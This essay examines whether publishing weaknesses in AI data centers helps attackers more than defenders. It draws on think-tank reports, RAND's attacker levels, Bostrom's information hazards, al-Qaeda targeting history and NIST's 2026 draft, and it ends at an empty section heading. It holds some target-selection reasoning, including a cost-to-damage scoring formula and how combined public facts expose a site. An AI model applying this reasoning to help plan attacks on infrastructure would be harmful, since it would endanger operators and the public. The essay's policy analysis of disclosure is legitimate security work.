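# Does public discussion of weaknesses in AI infrastructure help attackers?

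## What is published about AI data centers, and who might use it

An AI data center houses large numbers of specialized chips, with the power and cooling they need, to train or run AI models. Researchers, think tanks, journalists and governments write openly about how adversaries, from major states to lone attackers or employees, might disable or infiltrate these sites. People disagree about whether this writing does harm. Some think it teaches adversaries where and how to strike. Others think it gets weaknesses repaired, or that it supports deterrence and rules against attack.

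In *America's Superintelligence Project*, published in April 2025, Harris and Harris wrote that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion data center for more than six months. At their sources' request, they redacted the components and techniques involved, and they randomized the length of the redactions, which makes missing words harder to guess from the size of the gap. Harris and Harris work at Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security. They told TIME that an unredacted version had circulated in the White House, as Perrigo reported in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. One can object that the public version, even without the method, tells an adversary too much, or that it tells data center owners too little.

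### The parts of an AI data center

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, keeps a public database of the largest AI data centers. It counts a group of buildings as one data center if they stand near each other, share a hardware owner or operator, and run hardware specialized for AI. The 96 sites in the database have a combined capacity of 15.1 gigawatts for computing equipment, or 19.6 gigawatts including cooling and other overheads. New York City's peak demand, by comparison, is 11 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates a capital cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power, about two thirds of it for servers and networking. A single large site can therefore hold tens of billions of dollars' worth of equipment. Debates about attacking or protecting such a site often focus on its location, cooling, power, suppliers and staff.

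Location determines who can reach a site and which government protects it, and an operator cannot move a finished data center. The biggest cover tens to hundreds of football fields, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, so they are hard to hide, though smaller ones can fit unnoticed inside existing buildings. In *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, an assessment from the AI policy think tank IAPS, Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich expect energy and permit shortages to push many new sites outside the West, where they think attack is a greater danger.

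Power equipment brings in electricity from the grid or an on-site plant, converts it to a usable voltage and covers interruptions with backup generators. Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat, which the cooling equipment has to remove. Chips stop without power and must shut down or overheat without cooling, so losing either system can idle a hall full of undamaged hardware. Replacement may be slow. Harris and Harris found that many critical components were on back-order for years.

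Suppliers provide chips, servers, cables, transformers and cooling units for as long as the site runs, because parts fail and operators upgrade. They handle equipment before the operator does, and tampering at this stage could leave a hidden way in. IAPS lists such tampering among the techniques that defenders have neglected. Some components come mostly or entirely from China, and a rival government that controls the factories could also withhold spares when a damaged site needs them.

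Staff and contractors need access to run, repair and guard the site, so an insider threat (harm done by someone with authorized access, whether willing, bribed or coerced) is hard to stop with fences and passwords. The experts consulted for a RAND (2024) study of AI model theft generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the theft of research ideas, reports that workshop participants were most concerned about human intelligence (bribery, extortion, planted job candidates, and employees who talk too much). Neither study covers sabotage, but access that lets someone copy a secret may also let them damage a system.

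### A ladder of specificity

Two people can disagree about "publishing vulnerabilities" while picturing quite different texts. It helps to sort claims by how specific they are:

1. Data centers are vulnerable.
2. A class of system, such as cooling, is a weak point.
3. A given method works.
4. A given site has a given gap.

The more specific the published information, the less an attacker has to work out. Someone who knows only that data centers are vulnerable still has to find a weak system, a method and a site where the method would work. Knowing about a specific gap at a specific site removes most of that work, leaving mainly the attack itself.

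The public text by Harris and Harris sits mostly on the two lower rungs of the ladder, and the methods are redacted. It also includes the claim that *some* cheap method works, which is harder to place on the ladder. The claim gives no instructions, but an adversary can learn from it that such a method is worth looking for.

Plain facts about a site, such as its address, owner or power capacity, are not on the ladder because they don't describe a weakness. They become relevant when somebody combines them with a claim that is on the ladder. If a method works against a certain kind of equipment, and a public document shows which sites have that kind, a reader can infer something close to a gap at a named site, even though no author stated it. Combining separately harmless public facts into something useful to an attacker is usually called aggregation, or the mosaic effect.

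### Who publishes what

Strategy papers discuss how AI infrastructure affects relations between states, and they can make most of their arguments on the lowest rung. *The Compute Coalition*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Winter-Levy and Teddy Tawil, argues that this infrastructure will shape the global balance of power. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* raises the possibility that adversaries will target data centers to harm their rivals. The best-known strategic thesis is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), from 2025, which holds that rival states will deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage.

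Security assessments have to be more specific because they are written to get something fixed. The Gladstone and IAPS documents are examples, as is the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), which calls the continuity of computing a national security priority because an interruption could put vital national functions at risk. Rajic's shorter piece for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too* (2026), asks policymakers to consider protecting the buildings themselves.

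Official drafts are standards, rules and guidance that agencies publish for comment before adopting them. IAPS found no security standard specific to AI data centers and proposed that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develop one. NIST normally publishes its drafts, so work on a standard meant to close security gaps would begin with a public discussion of those gaps.

The remaining kinds of publication describe sites, mostly for reasons unrelated to security. Company announcements give locations, power capacity and sometimes the number of chips, but they are not always reliable. The Federation of American Scientists found official timelines that did not match the construction visible in satellite images. The law requires building and environmental permits, and local governments often post them online. A permit application can include the address, the owner, the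 number of buildings and the planned backup power, although local governments vary widely in what they release.

Satellite-based databases combine these sources. Epoch AI buys commercial images, compares them with permits, company statements and news, and estimates each site's power, computing capacity and cost. In November 2025 it estimated that its database covered 15% of the world's AI computing capacity, a figure quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By December 3, 2026 its estimate was 46%, with a range of 30% to 79%. No single public database is complete. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells companies a comparable model that is not public.

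News reports bring this information to a wider audience and are also a source for the databases. Epoch AI, for example, first learned of some sites from a newspaper.

### Who might use it

The value of a published page can depend on which adversary reads it. RAND's two studies sort adversaries into five levels of "operational capacity". The first is one person with some security expertise, several days and up to $1,000. The second is a capable professional with several weeks and $10,000. The third is ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million, and RAND also places well-resourced terrorist organizations and insiders at this level. The fourth is a standard operation by a leading intelligence agency, equivalent to 100 people working for a year with $10 million. The fifth is 1,000 people with several years and $1 billion, which RAND reserves for the handful of operations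 that the most capable states prioritize most.

RAND designed the scale to assess theft, mainly by digital means, and did not assess what each type of attacker could learn about a data center without help. The right-hand column below is therefore inference.

| Adversary | Nearest level on RAND's scale | What it can probably find out unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Capable state | 100 people and $10 million, up to 1,000 people and $1 billion | The whole public record, and much else through its own satellites, agents and intrusions |
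| Weaker state | Between ten people with $1 million and 100 people with $10 million | The public record and commercial images; less about the inside of distant sites |
| Violent group | Up to ten professionals and $1 million | Much of the public record, given time; perhaps not what the engineering details mean |
| Lone attacker | One person, $1,000 to $10,000 | What a web search and free images show |
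| Insider | Grouped with the ten professionals, with far fewer resources but real access | One workplace in more detail than any publication offers; little about others |

Capable states probably have the least to learn from published work. RAND advises defenders to assume that such states have methods unknown to outsiders, and many of its national security interviewees said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. People with special forces training also don't need published reports to find weaknesses. When Harris and Harris toured a data center with former special forces operators, the operators quickly and almost casually picked out severe ones.

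A lone attacker is in nearly the opposite position, with much to learn from published material but little capacity to use it. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judged that compromising hardware in the supply chain would take more resources than most amateurs have, whatever they had read. The experts also rated several routes, including exposed passwords and deceiving employees, as feasible even for the least capable attackers, because those routes depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

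Publication could therefore plausibly matter most to weaker states and organized violent groups. They may have the money and people for an operation but lack a first-rank intelligence service to plan it. If Harris and Harris are right that the price is $20,000 to $30,000, a group with the $1 million budget RAND describes could easily afford it, though a lack of knowledge might still hold the group back.

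### Marginal value and the limits of secrecy

Targeting information is information that helps an adversary choose a target, find it, pick a means of attack or judge the damage. This includes a map or a news photograph that shows whether an attack succeeded. Nearly any fact about a data center would qualify, so the definition is too broad for deciding what to publish.

A more discriminating test is a publication's marginal value, meaning what it adds to what an adversary already knows or could find out with little money or effort. Paid satellite images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and older or coarser ones are free. Even RAND's amateur with $1,000 can afford a picture of a site, so one more picture of a well-known building adds next to nothing. Satellite cameras can't see the chips inside, and Epoch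 AI reports that which AI company rents a given site is often secret too. A leak about either would add more than a photograph does.

The test is harder to apply to a database, which can save its reader months of work even if all the information in it was already public. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* names the public, researchers, policymakers and investors as the intended users, and Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher there, told 404 Media that insiders have plenty of proprietary data which many other people lack. That is a good reason to publish, but the people who lack the data include the weaker adversaries. Epoch AI already uses AI tools to search permit records, and anyone else can do the same. In 2026, people can therefore "cheaply find out" more than they could a few years ago, which lowers the marginal value of compiling public records.

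Those who favor openness often accuse the other side of security through obscurity, which means relying mainly on attackers' ignorance of a system to protect it. This describes an operator who leaves a weakness unrepaired because nobody has noticed it, but not one who stays quiet about a weakness while repairing it.

The classic argument against security through obscurity comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist who wrote on military ciphers in 1883. Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a cipher should stay safe even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army has to share its cipher system with many people, and sooner or later the enemy will capture a copy or bribe somebody. Secrecy should therefore depend on the key, which is small and can be replaced quickly.

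Some of this applies to data centers. Builders, suppliers, permit offices and former employees all know things about a site, so an operator who relies on all of them to keep quiet has planned badly. Passwords and access codes are like keys because the operator can change them within the hour. A data center's location, grid connection and cooling layout are more like the cipher system, and replacing them would take at least months or years. Disclosing a sound cipher system does little harm because the key still protects the message, but a building has no equivalent protection unless it already has physical defenses that work against an informed attacker. Kerckhoffs's principle is therefore a reason to build such defenses, but it does not show that publishing the layout is harmless while they are missing.

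## The case that public discussion helps attackers

Building defenses that hold against an informed attacker takes time, and until they exist, silence can look like the only protection. Yet hardly anyone seems to have argued publicly, under their own name, that people should stop discussing the weaknesses of AI data centers, and a limited search found no one who had. That is weak evidence about how many people hold the view, since someone who thinks a discussion is dangerous has a reason not to start one. People's actions show the view more clearly. For example, the sources who asked Harris and Harris for redactions evidently thought the missing details would help an attacker. The general argument has a longer history in other fields, and its parts apply fairly directly to data centers.

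### Four kinds of information hazard

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause harm. The paper catalogs these hazards but does not estimate how common the harms are or weigh them against the benefits of openness.

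A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the blueprint of a nuclear weapon. For a data center, it could be an engineering drawing of one site's power system or a list of the staff who hold access rights. An idea hazard comes from a general idea whose details a well-prepared reader can work out. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, and he adds that merely demonstrating that something is possible can encourage others to try it. The public statement by Harris and Harris that a cheap attack could idle a data center for months is an idea hazard.

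An attention hazard is the risk created by drawing attention to a potent idea or fact, even one that is already "known". Ten reports in a row that name cooling as the weak point of data centers may create an attention hazard, even though nine of them contain nothing new.

The template hazard is the vaguest of the four. It covers what people pick up by imitation, such as a company's way of organizing its work or the conduct of a role model. A published war game could be a template if it showed who decides what, and in which order, on the way to disabling a rival's computing. A milder example is the model in *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), which diagrams how a country builds AI capability out of chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers, and the levers by which a rival could degrade each of these. The levers are broad categories. Clancy and Naugle mention that a government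 can use the diagram to protect its own AI industry or to think about harming another's.

### What a rival fears losing

An adversary who wants to hurt a rich country can choose among ports, refineries, banks, power stations and many other targets. Bostrom calls this a vast search task, and anyone who points out a few especially promising options shortens it. Public debate can also reveal how badly a government would take the loss of a building, which a satellite image can't show. The American Security Project warns that data center disruptions could trigger cascading failures in other critical systems. Brookings describes the AI clusters planned for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as strategic assets of the United States in a volatile region. A military planner in a hostile state could read either passage as advice on which targets to choose.

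Bostrom points out that the more closely defenders focus their discussion on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions may be to an enemy. For example, an attacker could use an assessment that ranks weaknesses by seriousness to decide which to exploit first.

Research gains emphasis when the press retells it. Clancy and Naugle offer a qualitative model and call its measures notional. The trade site Help Net Security presented the model to a wider audience under a blunter headline, *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, and reported that an adversary can "locate, measure, and degrade" a nation's AI capability.

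The history of biological weapons includes a well-documented case of public warnings drawing attackers' attention to a weapon. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote to the head of its military committee that the group had become aware of biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly voicing concern about how easily people could make them. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, by René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna, quotes the message, which was on one of two computers that the journalist Alan Cullison bought in Kabul. Pita and Gunaratna think Zawahiri may have had in mind William Cohen, the US defense secretary, who had held up a bag of sugar on television in 1997 to illustrate the danger. Zawahiri was also using a Western book on the subject to find further literature.

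The episode is limited evidence. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced al-Qaeda's interest to the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, so the warnings may have mattered less than Zawahiri's message suggests. The program also never came close to an attack. It started with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, and its first scientist failed to obtain what he needed. By Zawahiri's account, American warnings changed what al-Qaeda tried to do, but they did not give it the ability to succeed. Warnings about data centers could be more dangerous, because biological weapons are hard to make, whereas Harris and Harris maintain that disabling a data center is cheap. If they are right, an attacker who noticed the target would face fewer obstacles.

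### Expert judgments and damage estimates

An adversary with several possible plans often can't tell which would work. Testing them costs money, takes time and may alert the target. When a named expert says that a certain kind of attack would succeed, the adversary can skip some of that testing. Harris and Harris drew on former special forces operators, whose background lends weight to the claim that such an attack would work, even with the method redacted.

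Redactions can have a similar effect. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable. His example of this, usually called the Streisand effect, is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects on long-term risks, observes in a digest of writing on information hazards that successful suppression leaves no trace, so it is unclear how often the effect occurs. Corey Wood, who researched the digest, thinks it is unlikely when someone controls the information from the start and has nothing to censor later. That gives writers on data centers a reason to omit a method entirely instead of printing it with visible gaps.

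Published estimates of cost and downtime help with a different decision, the choice of target. Suppose a planner scores each option by

p × L / c,

where p is the chance that an attack succeeds, L is the loss to the rival and c is the cost of the attack. Without help, all three are guesses. Harris and Harris put c at $20,000 to $30,000 and describe L as more than six months without a $2 billion data center, and their confidence implies that p is fairly high. On these figures, each dollar spent would idle $67,000 to $100,000 worth of data center. A planner who had never considered data centers now has a number to set beside the other options.

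Violent groups sometimes compare targets by the likely effect of attacking them. Ilardi (2008), in *Al Qaeda's Operational Intelligence*, describes a document posted on an al-Qaeda-linked website in December 2003. The document argued that the United States would most likely leave Iraq if the economic burden became too great, and that this burden would grow if allies withdrew. It compared Poland, Britain and Spain, and identified Spain as the most vulnerable because nearly all its people opposed the war.

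A published estimate can also mislead attackers. If the six-month figure holds only for sites without spare parts, an attacker who relies on it may waste the operation. Attackers also can't be sure the figures are honest, since people who want more spending on security have a motive to choose alarming ones.

### How harmless facts combine

Aggregation, or combining details from separate sources, can help attackers even when no author is careless. Suppose a company announces a data center and its planned capacity, which indicates how important the site will be. A building permit gives the address, the owner and the number of buildings. Satellite images show which buildings exist so far. A supplier's press release mentions the class of cooling equipment that the owner bought, and a security paper identifies that class as a weak point without discussing any particular site. None of the five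 sources reveals a weakness at a named site, but a reader who combines them can infer one.

Public sources are more useful to an attacker together than separately because each fills gaps in the others, and a shared name or address lets the attacker connect them. The attacker can also use one source to correct another. Someone who relied only on company announcements would sometimes plan around a building that did not exist yet, and checking a satellite image would prevent that mistake.

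When attackers combine details from several publishers, nobody is clearly responsible for the result, because each publisher can truthfully say that its own page added almost nothing. Under US classification rules, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items, but no official has that power over a company, a county permit office and a newspaper at once.

One person can compile this information. Patrick Quirk, who writes the newsletter ringmast4r, built a tool to collect data center locations for a commercial mapping project, cleaned the results and published the map. Quirk found it strange that nobody was publicly asking where the single points of failure were, or which regions would lose their connection if one building went down. Regulators should ask those questions, but attackers would ask them too, and now that the map is public, neither group has to collect the locations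 itself.

A new map of data centers helps attackers less if similar maps already exist. According to the Federation of American Scientists, even the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory offers an atlas of data centers based on open sources, though the accuracy of such listings varies.

Some compilations can be useful without being public. IAPS urges governments to make a comprehensive map of which data center components come from China, so that they can move those supply chains elsewhere. The map would show an adversary where supply is most fragile, but governments could act on it without publishing it.

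### The readers who gain most

Experts easily overlook weaker adversaries, who have the most to gain from somebody else's analysis. Nonlinear's digest warns against assuming that a fact is widely known because the writer knows it or because anyone could look it up. It argues that a typical criminal or terrorist is no mastermind and may miss a point that seems obvious to a specialist, but could learn it from the specialist's writing. Having the idea may be harder than carrying it out. In the digest's example, poisoning capsules of the painkiller Tylenol had long been feasible, but a wave of cases came only after publicity.

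Al-Qaeda's history offers some support, since what attackers knew or could find out about targets affected which ones they chose. Ilardi recounts that Ahmed Ressam, who wanted to attack an American airport at the turn of the millennium, considered three and chose Los Angeles because he had landed there before and had "an idea about it". Mohammed Atta, who led the September 11 hijackers, considered a nuclear facility near New York but dropped it because restricted airspace made reconnaissance flights impossible. Published photographs and plans might similarly make a data center feel familiar, although Ressam relied on having visited his target and Atta wanted to see his firsthand.

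American officials already worry about weak adversaries of this kind. Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of anti-tech extremists* links that concern to the dispute over data centers and reports that critics fear it will lead to surveillance and the criminalization of protest. It also reports that seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data center near their homes. Nearly all of these opponents are ordinary residents who need permits and site plans to argue their case at a hearing. A rule that withholds such documents from a lone attacker also withholds them from these residents.

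### Training material for people and for AI models

The worry that published weaknesses could teach people how to attack AI infrastructure now also extends to AI models, which learn from published text.

A web page can reach the user of an AI model in two ways. A developer may include the page in the training data, and the model may then retain some of the content after the page has disappeared. Or the model may retrieve the page through a search while answering a question, in which case taking the page down helps if no copies exist. Either way, the user no longer has to find and understand the original. This matters for a violent group that can download a permit but doesn't understand the engineering details.

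Patrick Fussell, who heads adversary simulation at IBM's security group X-Force, argues in IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* that AI can make public hacking research more useful to attackers. Security researchers have always shared techniques and tools in public, and criminals and states have always borrowed them. Fussell thinks the benefit usually outweighed the harm, partly because inexperienced attackers had to read carefully, set up a test environment and work through failures before they could use a published technique, which gave defenders time to respond. A model trained on published research can now help with much of this work. Fussell expects the most advanced research to move into private groups, and sees early signs of this in conference speakers who leave out their full code and vendors who vet their customers. This would make the field harder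 for newcomers to enter and leave security teams less able to rely on public research.

This is an experienced practitioner's opinion and forecast, and it includes no measurements. Epoch AI's use of AI tools on permit records shows that AI can help gather open-source information about data centers, but not how much time or money it saves. To measure that, one could ask two equally skilled groups to compile the same information, let only one group use AI, and compare their hours and errors.

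Fussell's argument also applies only partly to data centers. A hacker can practice a new technique on a home computer at almost no cost. Physically sabotaging a data center or recruiting an insider still takes people, access and luck, so AI probably helps more with planning such an operation than with carrying it out. Easier planning makes a finished database less important, but it makes scattered facts more dangerous because more people can combine them.

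### The 80 percent claim

US officials have long cited a statistic from al-Qaeda to argue for withholding information. In 2000, police in Manchester, England, searched an al-Qaeda member's home and found a training manual in a computer file. It later featured in the New York trial over the bombing of US embassies in Africa. The *Al Qaeda Training Manual* claims that a person who uses public sources, openly and legally, can gather "at least 80% of information about the enemy". The US Justice Department put only selected passages online because it did not want to help educate terrorists.

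The Register's *Rumsfeld orders .mil Web lockdown* (2003) reports that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld cited the manual's claim in a message to the armed services on January 14, 2003. He concluded from the manual that "our enemies access DoD web sites on a regular basis", and he wanted the services to remove material that could benefit adversaries from their websites. The Pentagon had already taken down or changed thousands of pages since September 2001, but in the year before the message it had still found more than 1,500 cases of sensitive material online, such as operational plans and documents marked for official use only.

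The manual doesn't support that conclusion. The passage lists newspapers, magazines, books, official publications and broadcasts, but not websites. According to the next sentence, the percentage varies with a government's policy on freedom of the press. Rumsfeld was also wrong that the manual was found in Afghanistan. *The Other Side of Open Source* (2005), a US National Security Agency staff article, gives the correct location but overstates the passage's meaning. It told employees that adversaries could use open sources to learn "exactly what we plan to do" with a very high level of certainty.

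Even in its original wording, the claim proves little. The manual does not explain how it arrived at 80%, or 80% of what, and it supports the figure with remarks it attributes to President Truman and the CIA director Allen Dulles. Information does not come in equal units, and an attack may depend on the other 20%, which the manual says comes from secret methods, including surveillance and recruited informants.

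Al-Qaeda's practice suggests that the fifth mattered a great deal. According to Ilardi, its principal planning document was the casing report, for which operatives watched a target in person. Three operatives observed financial buildings in the United States between August 2000 and April 2001, and the computer that held their reports reportedly also contained more than 500 photographs. Al-Qaeda would probably not have gone to such trouble if it could have learned nearly everything it needed from newspapers. These cases are old, though. Commercial satellite images and online permits now provide some of what a scout once had to see in person, but probably little about the inside of a guarded building. The manual is better evidence of intent, since it shows al-Qaeda told recruits to read public sources closely.

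Rumsfeld had advised staff to think about what might help an adversary before posting anything. Steven Aftergood, who directed the Federation of American Scientists' work on government secrecy, replied in Secrecy News' *Rumsfeld Wants More Info Off the Web* (2003) that practically anything could help an adversary in some conceivable scenario. He argued that this guidance alone would therefore remove nearly all accurate information from military websites. He accepted some withholding, however. After September 11, the Federation had removed some government information from its own website, including floor plans of a military communications complex, and Aftergood told The Register that he did not regret it.

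### Relevance and marginal value

Aftergood's objection applies well beyond military websites. A warning that draws attention, an expert's endorsement, a damage estimate and a compiled map are all relevant to an attack, but relevance is easy to establish. To show harm from publishing them, one must also show that they had marginal value for some adversary and that this made an attack more likely or more damaging.

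Nonlinear's digest has a similar test, called counterfactual rarity, based on how many other people already have the information or will soon have it anyway. A writer can estimate this from how much specialized knowledge it takes to reach the information, how counterintuitive it is, and how strong an incentive others have to find and share it. The fact that data centers need cooling has a rarity close to zero. A cheap method that few engineers would think of has a high rarity, which supports Harris and Harris's decision to redact theirs.

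General warnings are harder to judge because they contain no rare information, so any harm comes from drawing attention to the subject. Bostrom is right that this attention can matter, but anyone who objects to another article has to explain what it adds to an already widespread discussion. For some readers, it probably adds nothing. For example, Iran had its own strategic reasons to strike data centers in 2026, according to the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*.

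The best evidence would be more messages like Zawahiri's, in which an adversary describes what it read and what followed, but such messages rarely become public. People who favor silence can answer that publication can be delayed but not undone. That is a good reason to withhold a specific detail when its value to an attacker is in doubt. But a general rule of withholding anything in doubt would have much the same effect as Rumsfeld's standard, because there is nearly always some doubt about what adversaries already know.

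## The case that public discussion gets weaknesses repaired

Withholding every doubtful detail can also do harm, because someone who could have repaired a weakness may never hear of it. Advocates of open discussion argue, roughly, that capable states already know how to attack data centers, so silence hides little from them. They also argue that owners spend too little on security because others would bear much of the damage, and that public warnings attract money, standards and outside experts, which make the sites safer. The argument depends on every step, and there is less evidence for the later ones.

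### What silence hides, and from whom

In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reported that China had kept access to American communications, energy, transport and water networks for at least five years, aiming to disrupt them in a conflict over Taiwan. The FBI identified about 200 compromised organizations, according to the American Security Project, and the hackers spent ten months inside one small-town utility. The named victims are utilities, pipelines and similar infrastructure, not data centers. But data centers depend on such utilities, and a state that can study a network from the inside for years gains little from a think tank's description of it.

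When a data center operator keeps a physical intrusion quiet, the intruder knows what worked but the owners of similar sites do not. The American Security Project found that operators rarely report such intrusions to the government or the public, since no general rule requires them to.

Weaker states and violent groups lack such access, so the case for openness depends on whether publication leads to enough repairs to outweigh what these attackers learn from it.

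### Why owners may spend too little

IAPS argues that private firms are likely to underinvest in security because they do not bear the full cost of a breach, which can also harm national security and even the firm's competitors. Economists call such a cost an externality. Suppose an owner spends s on security, and the chance of a successful attack, p(s), falls as s rises, but by less with each extra dollar. A successful attack costs the owner A and everyone else B. An owner who considers only its own losses stops spending when the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of them:

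−p′(s) × A = 1.

For society as a whole, the right amount satisfies

−p′(s) × (A + B) = 1,

which means more spending whenever B is greater than zero. To take invented figures, let $10 million of protection lower the chance of a disabling attack by one percentage point. An owner who stands to lose $500 million would save $5 million on average, and so declines. If customers and the government would lose another $1 billion, the average saving is $15 million, and the protection was worth buying.

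The size of B depends on the attack. A developer whose AI model is stolen still has its own copy, and the danger from a hostile government holding the other copy falls largely on the public. If sabotage shuts down a site, the owner immediately loses revenue and perhaps hardware, so it bears more of the damage itself. The argument is therefore probably stronger for theft than for sabotage, although an outage at a site that runs government systems would also hurt many people outside the company.

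Some evidence suggests that security does lag. RAND (2024) set out five security levels to match its five levels of attacker. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry effort to reach level 5, estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing level 2 or moving into level 3, which is roughly protection against advanced criminal groups and insiders. A few had begun on level 4, and some were well below the rest. At level 5, a company could withstand a state that had made it a priority target. The estimate is informal, and no company has published figures to check it against.

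Incentives may not be the cause of such a shortfall. Thiergart describes level 5 as extremely hard to reach and thinks it will take cooperation between the industry and the government. IAPS concedes that attackers frequently breach even high-security government systems, whose owners have strong reasons to care about national security. Responsibility is also divided, because many defenses against a capable state depend on several vendors, and each can leave the problem to the others.

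Cost alone is a poor explanation for why owners have not bought defenses, at least the more basic ones. The American Security Project estimates that by 2030 the United States needs an extra $500 billion of investment in computing capacity and an extra $2 billion in physical and digital defenses, which would add 0.4% to the bill. If that estimate is even roughly right, owners could afford the defenses.

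Publicity changes what an owner stands to lose only if somebody with power over the owner reacts to it. A customer might go elsewhere, an insurer might raise the premium, or a government might make security a condition of a contract or an export license. IAPS wants a published standard largely so that all of them can ask owners to meet it. For that, they need to know what good protection consists of, but not where a particular site falls short.

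### What followed the warnings

RAND's 2024 study is the best-documented case of a public warning about AI security, and enough time has passed to look at its effects. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 from leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, the learned numbers that hold its abilities. RAND included most of them only on evidence that someone had already used them, so capable attackers would have learned little from the list. It included a few based on several experts' accounts of attacks with no public record, and those could have been new to someone.

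RAND accepted that AI companies hold information they cannot responsibly share, but it objected to leaving security entirely to internal teams, since one team's idiosyncratic view could then affect people far outside the company. It published its security levels to give companies and policymakers a common measure, so that a promise of "strong security" would have a definite meaning.

People in the industry have taken up RAND's security levels. Thiergart's group, the SL5 Task Force, is named after the top level and has about 40 members from across the industry. In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart said the group wanted American AI companies to have the option of level 5 security within three years, or sooner if possible. She also said it was working "quietly", so much of the engineering is not public even though the terms are.

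IAPS followed in September 2025 with an assessment that drew on 21 experts in digital and hardware security. It recommended a standard, government funding for neglected defensive research, a channel for AI companies and governments to share reports of incidents and near misses, and a shift of key supply chains away from China. Only the standard has to be public to work. The incident channel would probably fail if it were public, because companies would be reluctant to use it.

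IAPS's strongest reason for acting soon is that builders can include protection in a new design more simply and cheaply than they can add it to a finished building, and some features are impossible to add later. American data center operators raised their spending on physical assets by 40% between 2022 and 2024 and plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The case for publicity is stronger for unbuilt data centers, because a warning that reaches an architect this year can still change the design, while a warning about a finished site exposes a gap that the owner may need years to close.

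Outside experts can also find problems that owners miss, if they have enough information. IAPS suspects that AI chips are poorly defended against attackers who infer secrets from a chip's power use or electrical emissions, but independent researchers struggle to check because the designs are proprietary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* compares existing standards with what AI sites need and finds gaps. For now, it recommends starting from a proven federal baseline and recording where AI hardware needs something different. Any operator can follow that advice without disclosing anything about its own site.

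It is unknown whether all this has made any data center safer. The US government's AI Action Plan called for high-security data center standards in July 2025, and nearly a year later, the American Security Project noted that nobody had produced them. A convincing test would rate the same sites on RAND's scale before and after a public warning, and compare them with sites the warning didn't apply to. The better evidence that disclosure speeds repair comes from software, where a single fix can reach every affected machine.

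### NIST's draft threat analysis

NIST released the first official draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239; Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), on July 27, 2026, and accepted comments until September 25. The draft compares AI data centers with the supercomputers scientists use for large simulations, for which NIST had already published a threat analysis and a set of security controls. It covers 14 groups of threats and challenges, from stolen models to chips that silently make arithmetic errors, and proposes six kinds of remedy, including closer monitoring and human approval of critical actions.

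IAPS had proposed that NIST's Computer Security Division develop a standard together with the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Yang Guo and Bennett Tomlinson come from those two offices. But the AI Action Plan had called for standards two months before IAPS published, and Guo and Tomlinson cite that call in their introduction. Public advocacy may have influenced the timing or content of their work, but we cannot tell from the sequence of events whether it did.

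Most of the draft names classes of system as weak points, which puts it on the second rung of the ladder of specificity. In places it summarizes published research on particular methods, but it identifies no gap at a named site. Guo and Tomlinson analyze only the computing environment, meaning access, management, computation and data storage. They leave the site perimeter, buildings, power and cooling controls, supply chain and staff to a separate initiative, although they include short, general passages on tampered components and insiders.

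These exclusions may simply reflect that NIST was extending its own work on supercomputers. Guo and Tomlinson don't say that officials consider the physical side too sensitive to discuss. A few days before the draft appeared, NIST also held an open online workshop whose announced topics, according to its *Securing AI Data Center*, included supply chains, power, facility construction, and physical and personnel security. NIST was therefore willing to have outsiders discuss all of these topics, at least in general terms. The separate initiative will be better evidence of what officials consider too sensitive to publish, particularly if they release less detail about cooling controls than Guo and Tomlinson did about computers.

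The draft shows that NIST saw more benefit than danger in publishing a broad account of threats to the computers. One of its stated purposes is to promote sharing knowledge about AI data center security. But anyone can request the comments on the draft under the Freedom of Information Act, so a company with a serious security gap at its own site has good reason not to mention it. NIST can therefore collect general expertise through the comments, but probably not the most urgent facts.

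Not all the commenters want stricter security, because they include companies that will have to pay to meet the standard. In *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, the law firm Wiley told clients that the draft would help shape future expectations, and suggested that they use the comment period to secure enough flexibility in their obligations.

### Critical infrastructure status

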